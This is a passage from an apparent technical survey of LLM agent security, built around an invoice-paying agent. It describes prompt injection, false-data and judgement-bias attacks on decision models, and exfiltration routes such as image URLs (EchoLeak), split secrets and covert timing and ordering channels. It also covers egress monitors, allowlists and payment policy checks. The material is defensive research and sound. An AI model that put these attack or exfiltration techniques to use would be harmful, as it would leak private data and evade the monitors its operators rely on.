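Numbers can also influence a language model through training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told one model to be obsessed with an animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and used them to train a related model, which sometimes acquired the same obsession. They called this subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in models with downloadable weights. It depended on the size of the small add-on that a method called LoRA trains in place of the full model, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also largely disappeared when the system message differed between training and testing. In one set-up, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with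 the same message but only to 12.9% with an empty one. Subliminal learning changes a model's weights through training on many examples (10,000 in these experiments), whereas an instruction that an agent reads at run time can act only through the text in the current conversation. The experiments are therefore no evidence that the amount on a single invoice could steer the accounts agent, but they are a reason not to assume that training data is harmless because it contains only numbers.

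## Valid values that lead to wrong actions

A capacity limit stops a supplier from passing a sentence through a typed value, but one well-chosen value may be all the supplier needs. On invoice 4417, a fraudster's `iban` with correct check digits would satisfy the schema and contain nothing a text filter could detect, yet `schedule_payment` would send the money to the wrong account. Or suppose the accounts software uses a model to check whether the invoice matches the company's order, and changes `status` from received to approved if the model answers yes. That one-bit answer is enough to release the payment.

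### False facts, biased judgements and injected commands

A supplier can cause a wrong payment by giving a false fact, such as another party's account number, even if the agent reasons correctly from it. A supplier can also bias the agent's judgement without stating anything untrue, for example by arguing that a vaguely described service falls within the order. An injected command instead tells the agent to do something the employee never asked for.

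False account numbers, commands and biased judgements each need a different check. A false account number can be detected only by comparing it with a record that the supplier didn't write. Type-directed privilege separation can keep a command away from the model that chooses actions. Neither method detects a biased judgement, which may involve no false statement or command. The useful test for bias is whether the model would have made the same decision without the supplier's arguments.

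Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, define this test formally. Let $J(q,d)$ be the agent's decision on a request $q$ after reading untrusted data $d$, and let $\delta$ be added text that does not change the right answer. The agent has what they call judgment integrity if, for every such $\delta$,

$$J(q, d \oplus \delta) = J(q, d).$$

An agent that reviews papers fails the test if it gives a paper a higher score because the paper praises itself. Qu and colleagues say that CaMeL, the Google DeepMind design, fully protects against injected commands and forbidden data flows but doesn't protect judgement at all, because a biased review requires no unauthorised tool call. Judgement integrity doesn't cover false facts, so an agent may read an invoice correctly and still pay the fraudster's IBAN printed on it.

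Some attacks make a false fact look as if it came from a trusted source. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with text in an untrusted field that imitates the structure of the surrounding record. A parser treats such text as part of one string, but a language model may take it for a separate, trusted field. In the accounts example, text in `notes` could lead the model to read `status` as "approved" when the company's software lists it as "received". Strict parsing and canonical form don't prevent this, because the record is valid.

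The attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts on JSON data across six models. Against the best agent defences, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time, while this kind of false data succeeded up to 50% of the time. The agent keeps working on the user's task, so a defence that looks for a change of task does not detect the attack. A program that reads `status` directly from the database would not have this error.

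### Typed decision models

Since September 2026, researchers have studied these errors in typed decision models, which can't write prose. Such a model reads a description of a case and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns an answer with probabilities. TypeSafe AI announced one such model, Jev, on 15 September, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*. Jev can choose from a list of options, give a score on a scale or estimate the probability that a statement is true. OpenAI offers a similar service through its Decisions API.

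Applications can act on these answers directly, for example to route a support ticket or decide whether an agent may run a tool call. Many applications accept high-confidence answers automatically and send low-confidence ones to a person. The output can't contain an injected command for the next program, but an attacker who writes part of the case description may still influence which answer the model picks.

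In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) measured this with 510 cases from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of injections in tool results. In each case, Jev read a tool result containing the attacker's request, then chose the next action, usually from three options: finish the user's task, call the previous tool again, or call the tool the attacker wanted. The attacker's text raised the average probability of the attacker's tool by 0.043, but Jev chose that tool in only nine cases (1.8%). When the request came with a command to disregard earlier instructions, Jev never chose it.

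Wu and Lim then let a program reword each attack up to 24 times, using the probabilities Jev returned to see which versions worked better. The success rate rose to 3.5%, or 18 cases. Most of these were close decisions before any rewording. When the attacker's text was inside a longer tool result, the attack succeeded in all 12 cases with a small initial margin, compared with one of 468 cases with a large margin. But 14 of the 18 successes involved a single attacker goal, a request for emergency dispatch, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The study also did not test whether the chosen tool would have run.

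### Comments that add no facts

Other kinds of text influence Jev much more. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) added natural-sounding background sentences to questions that four decision systems had answered correctly. The sentences didn't tell the model which answer to choose. Within 64 attempts per decision, the added sentences changed 61.4% to 73.2% of correct decisions to a wrong answer chosen in advance. For Jev, the rate was 85.7% on tool-choice tasks, but in those tasks the sentences went into the user's own message, which a supplier can't edit.

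A changed decision can be correct, because a new fact can change the right answer. Three annotators reviewed 250 of the successful additions and judged by majority that 91.6% were natural, preserved the right answer and introduced no decisive evidence against it. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) reran the attack in *Same Facts, Different Decision* and found that 99 of 125 successes added a new fact. Both findings can be correct, because a new fact may leave the right answer unchanged. Whether an addition contains a new fact still matters to a defender, who can check a fact against the company's records but can't check an opinion that way.

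Wang and colleagues therefore built an attack that isn't allowed to add facts. The attacker can append up to ten comments, each labeled as coming from outside. One language model writes comments that reinterpret the existing facts or the question's criterion. Another, which doesn't know the right answer, discards any comment that contains a new fact, an order or a claim of authority. They took 300 items from three public benchmarks and attacked the 216 that Jev initially answered correctly.

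The comments changed 75 of those decisions (34.7%). A separate model confirmed that 65 of the 75 broke none of the rules, and counting only those lowers the rate to 30.1%. On five other decision models, the comments changed 47% to 67% of the correct decisions tested. When Wang and colleagues repeated the queries five times, 72 of the 75 successful attacks on Jev worked every time.

The stricter rate was 59.7% on questions that required a judgement about a long story, but 17.6% on yes-or-no questions about a passage. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how open-ended the questions are. An accounts application can reduce the problem by asking narrower questions, such as "Does the order list this item number?" instead of "Is this invoice reasonable?", because they give a supplier less to argue about.

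### Why commands fail and other text succeeds

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared commands with other claims more directly. The researchers tested seven decision models on 240 records from 16 tasks, such as routing a complaint or deciding whether a password found in code is real. They treated each possible wrong answer as a separate target, which gave 990 targets per model. They counted only records that the model had answered correctly before the attack. The attacker could only add text to the end of one field.

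A plain command succeeded 1.2% to 2.1% of the time on two versions of Jev and on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. When Birur and colleagues added a false statement that someone had already made the decision, the rate for gpt-6-luna rose from 1.2% to 68.2%. They then used the returned probabilities to search for the best text for each record and target. The success rate ranged from 31.6% of targets for Jev 1.14 to 99.4% for GLiNER2.5, a small classifier. About half of the successful texts for the two Jev versions and gpt-6-luna contained no directive.

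The table compares results for Jev 1.13, which all four studies tested.

| Study | Text added by the attacker | Queries allowed per target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Lim | Request for another action | 1 | 1.8% |
| Wu and Lim | The same request, reworded using Jev's probabilities | 25 | 3.5% |
| Birur and colleagues | Nine fixed texts, on average | 1 | 7.5% |
| Birur and colleagues | Text tailored to the record and the wrong answer | 256 | 36.6% |
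| Wang and colleagues | Labelled comments without new facts | 100 | 34.7% |
| Xu and colleagues | Unlabelled background sentences | 64 | 61.4% |

The low and high rates are compatible because the attackers and tasks differed. The higher rates come from attackers who could try many versions and keep the best. A supplier who sends one invoice and never sees the model's probabilities is closer to the single-query rows. In most of the 510 tool-choice cases, the attacker's tool had nothing to do with the user's request, so Jev clearly favored the right action before the attack. Birur and colleagues found a similar pattern across their tasks. Attacks on Jev succeeded 3% to 9% of the time when the text of a complaint or contract clause determined the answer. When the task was to pick the file that a software fix had changed, several answers were plausible, and attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the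 time across all models.

The content of the text also matters. Birur and colleagues suggest that these models are meant to read records containing review notes and earlier decisions, so training them to distrust commands doesn't teach them to distrust a claim that someone has already made a decision. Their data fit this explanation but don't prove it. A company that tests its model only with explicit commands could conclude that the model is nearly immune.

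Results on one kind of attack are also weak evidence about another. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 30 text model configurations and found that resistance to small changes in the input did not imply resistance to prompt injection. They also found that checking whether the right answer had stayed the same substantially lowered the measured attack success rates. A similar review in *JevAdvBench* (2026) kept 5,586 of 7,802 candidate attacks.

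### A typed interface and a chat interface

Birur and colleagues attacked what appears to be the same model, gpt-6-luna, through both the Decisions API and an ordinary chat interface. Tailored attacks reached their target 88.2% of the time through the Decisions API and 76.5% through chat. Setting the model's reasoning to high lowered the chat rate to 59.9%. The attacker could obtain every wrong answer, in separate attempts, on 77.2% of records through the Decisions API and 45.2% through chat without reasoning.

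The comparison shows that restricting the answers gave this model no protection against an attacker who wanted a permitted but wrong answer. It doesn't show that typed output makes a model easier to manipulate, because the two interfaces also differ in their hidden instructions, in how they present the options and in how they produce an answer. The typed interface also gives the attacker precise feedback by returning probabilities to two decimal places in one call, while the chat attack had to estimate them from nine samples.

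Confidence thresholds protected some models much better than others. At a threshold of 0.85, attackers could replace between 0.3% and 4.9% of confident correct answers with confident wrong ones on four of the models, including both versions of Jev. On gpt-6-luna, they could replace about 20%. Failed attacks still pushed many correct answers below the threshold, so an attacker could fill the review queue without changing any decisions.

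### The provenance gate

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't judge the attacker's text. Their Provenance Gate divides the case into the original record $s_0$, entries $A$ from sources authorised to change the facts, and entries $U$ from everyone else. It asks the model $M$ the question $q$ again without $U$ and returns

$$d_T = d(M(s_0 \oplus A, q)),$$

where $d$ turns the model's answer into a decision. If the decision with all entries included is different, the gate holds the change and reports it. It also asks whether an authorised entry has changed the rule instead of the facts, and sends such cases to a person. The defence needs at most one extra query.

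The gate calculates its output from inputs that don't contain $U$, so nothing in $U$ can change that output. This holds only if the model gives the same answer to the same input, which Jev does approximately, and the application labels every source correctly.

The gate blocked all 75 replayed attacks, holding 74 and sending one to a reviewer. Four defences that rely on instructions or markers in the prompt blocked 41% to 57%, and fewer when the attacker adapted to them. The gate's perfect score follows largely from the design, because none of the attacks included authorised entries. The gate therefore returned the decision Jev had made before the comments arrived, and the test used only items on which that decision was right. A second test, on 18 synthetic records, is more informative about how often the gate obstructs authorised changes. The gate accepted all of them with Jev, but held or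 escalated 45.5% with the smallest model.

The gate can't detect untrusted text that the application has put in the record by mistake, or a false entry from a compromised authorised source. It also holds honest corrections from outsiders until an authorised person confirms them. The accounts agent has a further problem because the supplier writes most of the record that the model has to judge. The application could treat `notes`, the line descriptions and later emails as unauthorised and leave only the amount and account number in the record. This would remove the supplier's arguments, but the amount and account number could still be false.

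### From a wrong choice to a wrong action

A wrong choice causes harm only if the application acts on it. In *Poisoned into Action*, Wu, Chang and Yan (2026) traced Jev's choices to their effects in a small pilot. They built 20 tasks in two simulated workflows, releasing documents and responding to security incidents, and ran each task three times per condition. One program carried out Jev's choice, and another checked the saved result against rules that Jev couldn't read.

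The attacker added a misleading document to the collection that the system searched for reference material. The document reached Jev in all 60 runs and led to five wrong actions, each of which left an urgent incident in the ordinary queue. When the attacker added a second document to help the first appear in the search results, the misleading text reached Jev in 57 runs and led to one wrong action. Jev's confidence was below 0.3 in all six cases, so a confidence threshold of 0.3 would have stopped them.

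Wu and colleagues distinguish between wrong choices, wrong actions and breaches of the security rule. For example, escalating a harmless incident is a wrong action but doesn't breach a rule that sets a minimum level of response. In another condition, a false note in the case description led to ten wrong actions but no breaches. For the accounts agent, holding a valid invoice and paying a fraudulent one are both errors, but only the second loses money to an attacker.

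They also tested a gate that removes each low-trust source in turn, repeats the search and allows the action only if Jev's choice stays the same. It blocked the one wrong action in the two-document condition, but also ten of the 59 correct ones. Without an attack, it blocked 16 of 60 correct actions. Twelve of those 16 were blocked because of a flaw in the rule, which allowed no action when there was no low-trust source to remove. Correcting the flaw restored all twelve. The pilot had few tasks, and none of the three comparisons planned in advance gave a statistically significant result, so it is better evidence about what to measure than about how often such attacks succeed.

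### Is misinformation a separate problem?

Jacob and colleagues exclude false values from their definition of prompt injection because such values do not change the model's underlying task. This boundary is reasonable for a method that keeps commands away from the privileged model. It lets them make a precise claim about commands, and no method of separating instructions from data could guarantee that a supplier tells the truth. Invoice fraud also doesn't depend on AI, since a clerk can mistake a false account number for a real one.

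The opposing view is that the user suffers the same loss either way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that separating instructions from data is unlikely to be enough, because adversarial data can still corrupt a tool's arguments even when the agent follows no outside instruction. Choi and colleagues go further and classify their false data as a form of indirect prompt injection.

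The distinction helps a defender choose a control. If a careful clerk with the same invoice would make the same mistake, the company needs better records or payment procedures, and a more resistant model won't help much. If the clerk or an ordinary program would not be deceived, as with text in `notes` that imitates an approved status, the weakness is in how the agent reads data, and its developer should fix it there. The distinction does harm when a company takes a 0% success rate for injected commands, such as the one for type-directed privilege separation, to mean it is protected against fraud.

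### Checking the value and its source

The most direct check on `iban` is a comparison with the account number that the company stored when it first approved the supplier. An ordinary program should look up that number by `supplier_id` and compare the two exactly. It can check the amount against the purchase order in the same way, and read `status` from the accounts software instead of from the model's account of it. (Rules on values and state can make these comparisons a condition of every payment.)

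Giving the model the correct record and letting it make the comparison is less reliable. In a separate test, Wu and colleagues placed the misleading document in Jev's context. Wrong actions fell from 119 of 120 runs to 55 when the context also included the correct reference. With a neutral document in place of the misleading one, adding the reference reduced wrong actions from 60 to zero, so it helped mainly by supplying information the task required. Asking several models does not replace an independent record either. In Birur and colleagues' study, all seven models were right on 641 targets before the attack. The attack succeeded against at least one model on every one of these targets, and against all seven on 72 of them.

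Comparing an account number with the stored record works only if the record is protected from fraudulent changes. If a supplier can change its account number by email, a fraudster can pose as the supplier, and the comparison will then approve the fraudster's number. The company needs to know who made each change and through which channel, and to accept a new account number only after confirming it through contact details it already had. It can't rely on a phone number printed on the invoice, because whoever wrote the false IBAN could have written the phone number too.

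Some errors will pass these checks, for example when the company has no earlier record of a new supplier. A person should then confirm the payment before the bank sends it, since the company may not be able to recover the money. The confirmation screen should show the account number and amount that the tool will use, where each came from and whether either has changed since the last payment. If it shows only the agent's summary, the reviewer may approve the same false value that misled the agent. Asking for confirmation only when an action is hard to reverse keeps requests few enough for the reviewer to read each one.

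## How data leaves through tool calls

Checks on the account number and amount protect the company's money but not its private data. A dishonest supplier might want a rival's prices or an access key from an old email in the company's mailbox. The supplier can use an injection in the invoice to tell the agent to find this information, but also needs a way to receive it. The agent could send it in an email or a payment, or, if it has a tool that opens web pages, in a request to the supplier's website.

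### Routes out of an agent

This problem predates language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. Lampson identified three routes for a leak: the program can write the data to storage that its owner can read, hide it in a legitimate channel such as the bill for its services, or use a covert channel, which is "not intended for information transfer at all", such as its effect on the computer's speed. Lampson also observed that a leak generally leaves no evidence, unlike poor work, which shows in the program's output.

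A payment can carry data the way Lampson's bill does. If an invoice is for €5,000 and the agent pays €5,000.37, the cents give the supplier a number from 0 to 99, or about 6.6 bits. Requiring the payment to match the purchase order exactly would prevent this.

In an overview of its own defences, Microsoft (2025) lists four ways data can leave current assistants. The model can put private data in the address of an image on the attacker's server, and the user's browser then sends the data when it loads the image, without a click. An ordinary link works similarly but needs a click. A tool can send the data directly, for example in the body of an email. If the attacker can see whether the agent has called a tool, the agent can also leak one bit by calling it or not.

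### What the final answer leaves out

A guard on the final answer doesn't check the arguments of `send_email`, which can contain private data even when the prose is redacted, as happened with GPT-5.2. The answer also doesn't show the number, order or timing of calls. "I have scheduled the payment for invoice 4417" can be a true and complete answer to the employee even if the agent has also emailed a rival's prices to the supplier. The guard can check an image address that the model writes in the answer, but it still has to recognise the address as a leak.

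In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured leaks by monitoring outgoing network traffic (egress). They put a secret in the context of a small open model, Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters, and asked it to summarise a web page. The application automatically added a preview of the page to the prompt. The page contained an instruction to send the secret to a server they controlled. They varied where the instruction appeared, whether the page came through a redirect, and whether the model had to send the secret whole or in four pieces.

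The server received a request in 423 of 480 runs (88%) and in none of 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless. The test favoured the attacker, since the secret was already in the prompt and the system message only explained the tool format. The 88% success rate is also a poor guide to newer models, which vary widely in how often they follow injections. The 95% figure matters more for guard design, because a model that resists more attacks can still leak data without any sign in its final answer when one succeeds.

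Splitting the secret defeats a different guard, the pattern filter for access keys, which looks for a known prefix or a string of the right length. A piece of four characters usually has neither. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, because the model had to follow longer instructions. The server received a request in about 77% of the runs with splitting and 99% of those without. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable sensitive data fell from 97% to 26%. These measurements need some caution, because the reported figure for the first three requests is only 16%, and by the study's definition it should be at least as high as the figure for the first request. To catch the pieces, a guard has to keep a record of earlier requests and check them together.

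### Comparing channels in agent pipelines

*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how private data leaks from several parts of an agent under one protocol. The attacker is a user who types queries and can see a particular output. Huang and colleagues ran 30 queries against each set-up, repeated everything five times and tested five models. They recorded how often an attempt revealed at least one private item and how often it revealed every item the agent had retrieved for that query.

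| Where the data came out | Attempts that revealed something | Attempts that revealed everything |
|---|---|---|
| Output of an agent that reuses past records | 100% | 100% |
| Answer based on retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Arguments of a tool call | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool result repeated to the user | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The ranges cover the five models. The ranges for tools are wide because the same channel can leak rarely with one model and almost always with another. When Huang and colleagues removed the explicit requests for private data from the tool prompts, leaving only ordinary tool use, no model leaked in more than 7% of attempts. The test systems were small and controlled (the document store held five items), so the channels may rank differently in a real product.

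They also checked 200 outputs by hand. Half contained useful private information, but an exact comparison had missed 12 of those 100 because the model had paraphrased or compressed the data. A filter that searches outgoing emails for another supplier's exact payment terms would miss a paraphrase too.

### The capacity of a pattern of calls

An agent can also leak data without putting it in any argument. Suppose an injection asks the agent to open one of eight pages on the supplier's website, depending on a fact in the mailbox. Each address is harmless, but the choice between them tells the supplier something. As with an enum, a choice among *k* destinations can carry at most log₂ *k* bits, so eight pages allow 3 bits. If the supplier can see the order in which the agent handles *k* items, the order can carry

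$$\log_2(k!) \text{ bits.}$$

Eight unpaid invoices from the same supplier can be arranged in 40,320 orders, so their order can carry about 15.3 bits. Content inspection has nothing to find, because the signal is only in the order. Explicit secrecy, a guarantee that private data isn't copied into an output, doesn't cover such signals either.

These are upper limits, and real agents are noisy. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how often an outsider could use an agent's requests to their website to tell which of four options matched the agent's private task. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

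| What the outsider observes | Most it can carry | Recovered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Which of *k* addresses the agent requests | log₂ *k* bits | 93.8% |
| Whether a request arrives | 1 bit | 89.6% |
| How many requests arrive, with *k* possible counts | log₂ *k* bits | 73.5% |
| The order of *m* requests | log₂(*m*!) bits | 67.9% |
| How much data the agent fetches, in *b* size ranges | log₂ *b* bits | 62.4% |
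| How long the agent waits, in *b* time ranges | log₂ *b* bits | 58.6% |

The percentages count only trials in which a signal arrived, which happened in 41.5% of trials for the amount-of-data channel and at least 87% for every other channel.

Errors reduce the capacity without closing the channel. If an outsider misreads a share *e* of the signals, and each wrong reading is equally likely, a choice among *k* options carries

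$$\log_2 k + e\log_2 e + (1-e)\log_2(1-e) - e\log_2(k-1) \text{ bits.}$$

With four options and no errors, this is 2 bits. At the measured error rates, it is about 1.6 bits for the choice of address and 0.4 bits for timing. An attacker can compensate for the errors by repeating signals. Lampson had made the same point about a program's effect on system performance, which can carry information reliably as long as it isn't zero.

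### What a request limit buys

Suppose the mailbox contains a random 96-bit access key and each web request can reveal at most 3 bits. The supplier needs at least

$$\left\lceil \frac{96}{3} \right\rceil = 32 \text{ requests}$$

to receive the whole key. If the application allows ten requests, the supplier can learn at most 30 bits. The other 66 bits leave about 74 billion billion possible keys, far too many to try against a login service.

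That limit protects the key only if the application counts requests across conversations, or if the company replaces the key before an attacker could collect all of it. If the count restarts with each invoice, four invoices allow 40 requests, which is more than enough to leak the whole key. The 3 bits must also include everything the supplier can observe about a request, such as its timing. If the agent can write any web address, the whole key fits into 16 Base64 characters and can be sent in one request.

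A request limit does little to protect short secrets. A random four-digit PIN contains about 13.3 bits, so five requests could reveal it. Whether a rival's bid is below €10,000 is a single bit, which one request could reveal.

Under an older rule of thumb for secure computers, covert channels of less than one bit per second were acceptable in most settings. At one bit per second, a 96-bit key would leak in 96 seconds. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, argued that many applications should not tolerate even low-bandwidth channels. The accounts agent makes far fewer than one call per second, but its most valuable secrets are short, so a limit on total bits is more useful than a limit on bits per second.

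Lampson proposed a stricter remedy called masking, in which the customer, not the confined program, determines everything that goes into the channel. Customers willing to accept some leakage could instead bound the channel's capacity, which takes fewer resources. For the accounts agent, masking could mean that ordinary software pays all approved invoices at a fixed hour, in order of invoice number. The supplier then learns nothing from the order or the time of day. It still learns whether the company has paid, which it has a right to know.

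### A monitor for outgoing messages

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that combines content inspection with a limit on capacity. The design assumes that an attacker already controls what the agent tries to send, but not the monitor. All outgoing message text passes through one point, where ten stages can rewrite, delay or cancel it.

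The monitor first deals with known ways to hide data. It removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts JSON keys in a standard order, since their order can carry data. It then looks for credentials and for sensitive values that it tagged when they entered the agent. Later stages can standardize spacing and punctuation, replace synonyms with a single word, and control when messages leave.

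For encodings the monitor doesn't know, it keeps a capacity ledger for each destination. A scanner estimates the most that a message could hide. It counts a Base64 string of *n* characters, for example, as up to 6*n* bits. The ledger works like a prepaid balance that refills at a steady rate. Each estimate reduces the balance, and once it reaches zero the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. If the balance starts at *B* bits and refills by *r* bits a day, a destination can receive at most

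$$B + rt$$

estimated bits in *t* days. With a balance of 40 bits and a refill of 8 bits a day, a 96-bit key would take a week. The ledger adds up small pieces that a filter on single requests would miss. But each destination has its own balance, so an attacker with many destinations could collect a little through each one unless the company also restricts where the agent can send data.

Metere tested the monitor with working programs that hid random bits in messages and then tried to recover them. In the default mode, the monitor destroyed everything hidden in invisible characters, look-alike letters, text-direction controls and key order. It flagged data hidden in spacing, punctuation, synonyms and Base64 in every trial but let it through, because the stages that check for these methods only write to a log until the company turns on enforcement. When every stage was enforcing, the recovered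 bits contained no information about the hidden ones in any text or timing test. Rounding the sending times had left about a fifth of the timing channel open, so the monitor had to release messages at a fixed pace.

The full set of 15 tests also covered images and sound. The monitor completely closed 14 of the 15 channels. The other was the average brightness of an image, which the monitor limited to 3 bits per image and could not reduce further without ruining the picture.

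Metere wrote both the monitor and the test programs, and the monitor has a specific countermeasure for most of the carriers. The results are therefore good evidence about those encodings but weak evidence about how well the ledger limits unknown ones. The ledger depends on the scanner's estimate, which could be too low for data hidden in natural-sounding prose. The estimate could also be too high for harmless reference numbers, which would then use up the balance. Stricter enforcement also delays and rewords legitimate messages. Because the monitor receives only message text, the amount and date in `schedule_payment` would need their own checks. Even a perfect version would let the agent leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

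### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product that answers employees' questions from their emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could extract this data by sending an employee one email.

Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that when the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal material and follow the email's instructions. It then put private data in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and that request carried the data out.

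Copilot had three safeguards against this, and all of them failed. A classifier checked incoming text for injections, but the email was worded like an ordinary message to a person. An output filter removed external links from answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing one. A browser policy allowed images only from about 30 listed addresses, several of which covered every subdomain, but one permitted Microsoft service would fetch pages from other websites on request. The browser could therefore contact the attacker through Microsoft's server without connecting to any address outside the list.

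Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. According to the paper, Copilot now removes embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*.

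Microsoft's record of the flaw, which the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces, classifies it as a failure to neutralise output before another component uses it. This is a conventional software weakness, and developers can fix it without solving prompt injection. Microsoft describes the same approach in its overview, saying it uses fixed rules to block known exfiltration routes because some injections will get past its detectors. But each rule covers only the routes its designers thought of. Adam Logue's later attack on Copilot, for example, used a link in a diagram. In June 2026, Microsoft's *CVE 2026 42824* announced another flaw, which the company had already fixed, that could let an outsider obtain information from Copilot.

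### Destination allowlists and content inspection

A destination allowlist specifies the only places an agent may send data. It works without recognising the data, so encoding or splitting a secret doesn't bypass it. Lan and colleagues tested an allowlist and other defences against their most reliable form of attack, with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data left |
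|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system message | 67% | 67% |
| Markers around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

The allowlist result is the clearest because the agent tried to send data in every run and the allowlist blocked it every time. The zeros for the two content filters are harder to interpret. They inspect a request after the model has written it, so they should not have reduced the number of attempts. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking values while the filter that detects them was active, but they don't explain how the model could have known about the filter. The sample key in their paper is also not random enough to reach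 that filter's threshold, so the filter would have let it through.

The allowlist's task was also easy, because it contained four exact domains and the attacker's server was not among them. Copilot's list was much longer and included a service that could relay requests. Lan and colleagues warn that attackers can also use compromised legitimate websites or redirects on trusted ones. A developer should therefore list exact addresses where possible, check every redirect, and leave out any service that fetches other addresses or lets outsiders publish pages. Such designs can still have gaps. In 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found one in Claude's web-fetching tool, which Anthropic had designed to prevent exfiltration.

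The allowlist also has to operate where the requests leave. In a 2025 attack called ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's research agent read a malicious email in a connected Gmail account and sent private data to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request came from the provider's servers, so it might not appear in the user's browser logs or the company's logs. For the same reason, a firewall in the company's office would not have stopped it.

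For the accounts agent, an allowlist could block unknown websites and limit `send_email` to the company's stored contact addresses. It can't stop the agent from emailing a rival's prices to the dishonest supplier, because the supplier is a legitimate recipient. Content inspection can search the email for other suppliers' account numbers and prices, but it would miss a paraphrase or an unfamiliar encoding. A fixed template is safer for routine messages. If ordinary software fills in the invoice number and the model chooses only one of four status messages, the text of each email can carry at most 2 bits.

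## Policies that check types, values and state

A destination allowlist checks one argument of one tool, and a policy extends this kind of check to whole calls. Before the application runs a tool, an ordinary program checks the arguments, the company's records and earlier events against written rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends putting controls at this point because the model can act only through tool calls. The program can refuse a harmful call whether an injection or a mistake led to it.

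### A payment rule in five checks

For the accounts agent, the most important policy covers `schedule_payment`. Suppose the tool takes an invoice number, an amount and an account number. The program could check each call like this:

```
check_payment(call):
    require call fits the schema, with no extra fields
    require 1 <= call.amount_cents <= 1000000

    invoice  = accounts.find(call.invoice_id)
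    supplier = register.find(invoice.supplier_id)
    require call.iban == supplier.iban

    require invoice.status is neither "paid" nor "disputed"
        and log has no payment for call.invoice_id

    require log has an employee's approval of exactly
        (call.invoice_id, call.amount_cents, call.iban)

    add a pending payment to log
    run schedule_payment(call)
```

The program refuses the call if any requirement fails or if it can't find a record. The schema and range checks need only the call. The other three checks need data that the supplier can't write: the register of suppliers, the status of the invoice, and the log of approvals and payments. The program has to read these data directly, not take them from the model.

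Suppose an employee has approved a payment of €1,840 for invoice 4417 to the supplier's registered account, but the attached PDF shows a fraudster's account number. The agent makes three calls in a row.

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| €1,840 to the account in the PDF | Refused | The account doesn't match the register |
| €1,840 to the registered account | Allowed | All five checks pass |
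| The same payment again, because the tool's reply timed out | Refused | The log already has a payment for this invoice |

The last refusal depends on adding the pending payment to the log before the tool runs. If the program logged the payment only after the bank confirmed it, a retry in the meantime could pay the invoice twice. The program also has to check the log and add the entry in one uninterrupted step, so that two simultaneous calls can't both pass.

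### What a schema can stop

Schema validation takes less work than the other checks. It rejects negative amounts, amounts written as text and invented fields that might carry private data. The schema used for security can also be much narrower than the one in the tool's definition. If the employee asked only about invoice 4417, the program can fix `invoice_id` at that number for the whole conversation, so the agent can't pay any other invoice. The program should validate the finished call even if the model uses constrained decoding.

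*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines JSON Schema policies with a pattern filter that searches every string in a call's arguments, up to 32 levels deep. The guard blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, but these used known techniques, so the result is weak evidence about new ones. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries with an "or" condition that matched a pattern for SQL injection, so the text filter caused the false alarms, not the schemas.

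### LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, describe a guard that can make all five kinds of check. They wrote it in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A LeanGuard policy has permits, which allow a class of actions, requirements, which add conditions, and forbids, which block actions outright. For a proposed call and its context *c*, the guard's decision is

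$$D(c) = \text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p \in \mathcal{P}} p(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{r \in \mathcal{R}} r(c) \;\land\; \bigwedge_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \lnot f(c) \;\land\; \text{ErrorFree}(c),$$

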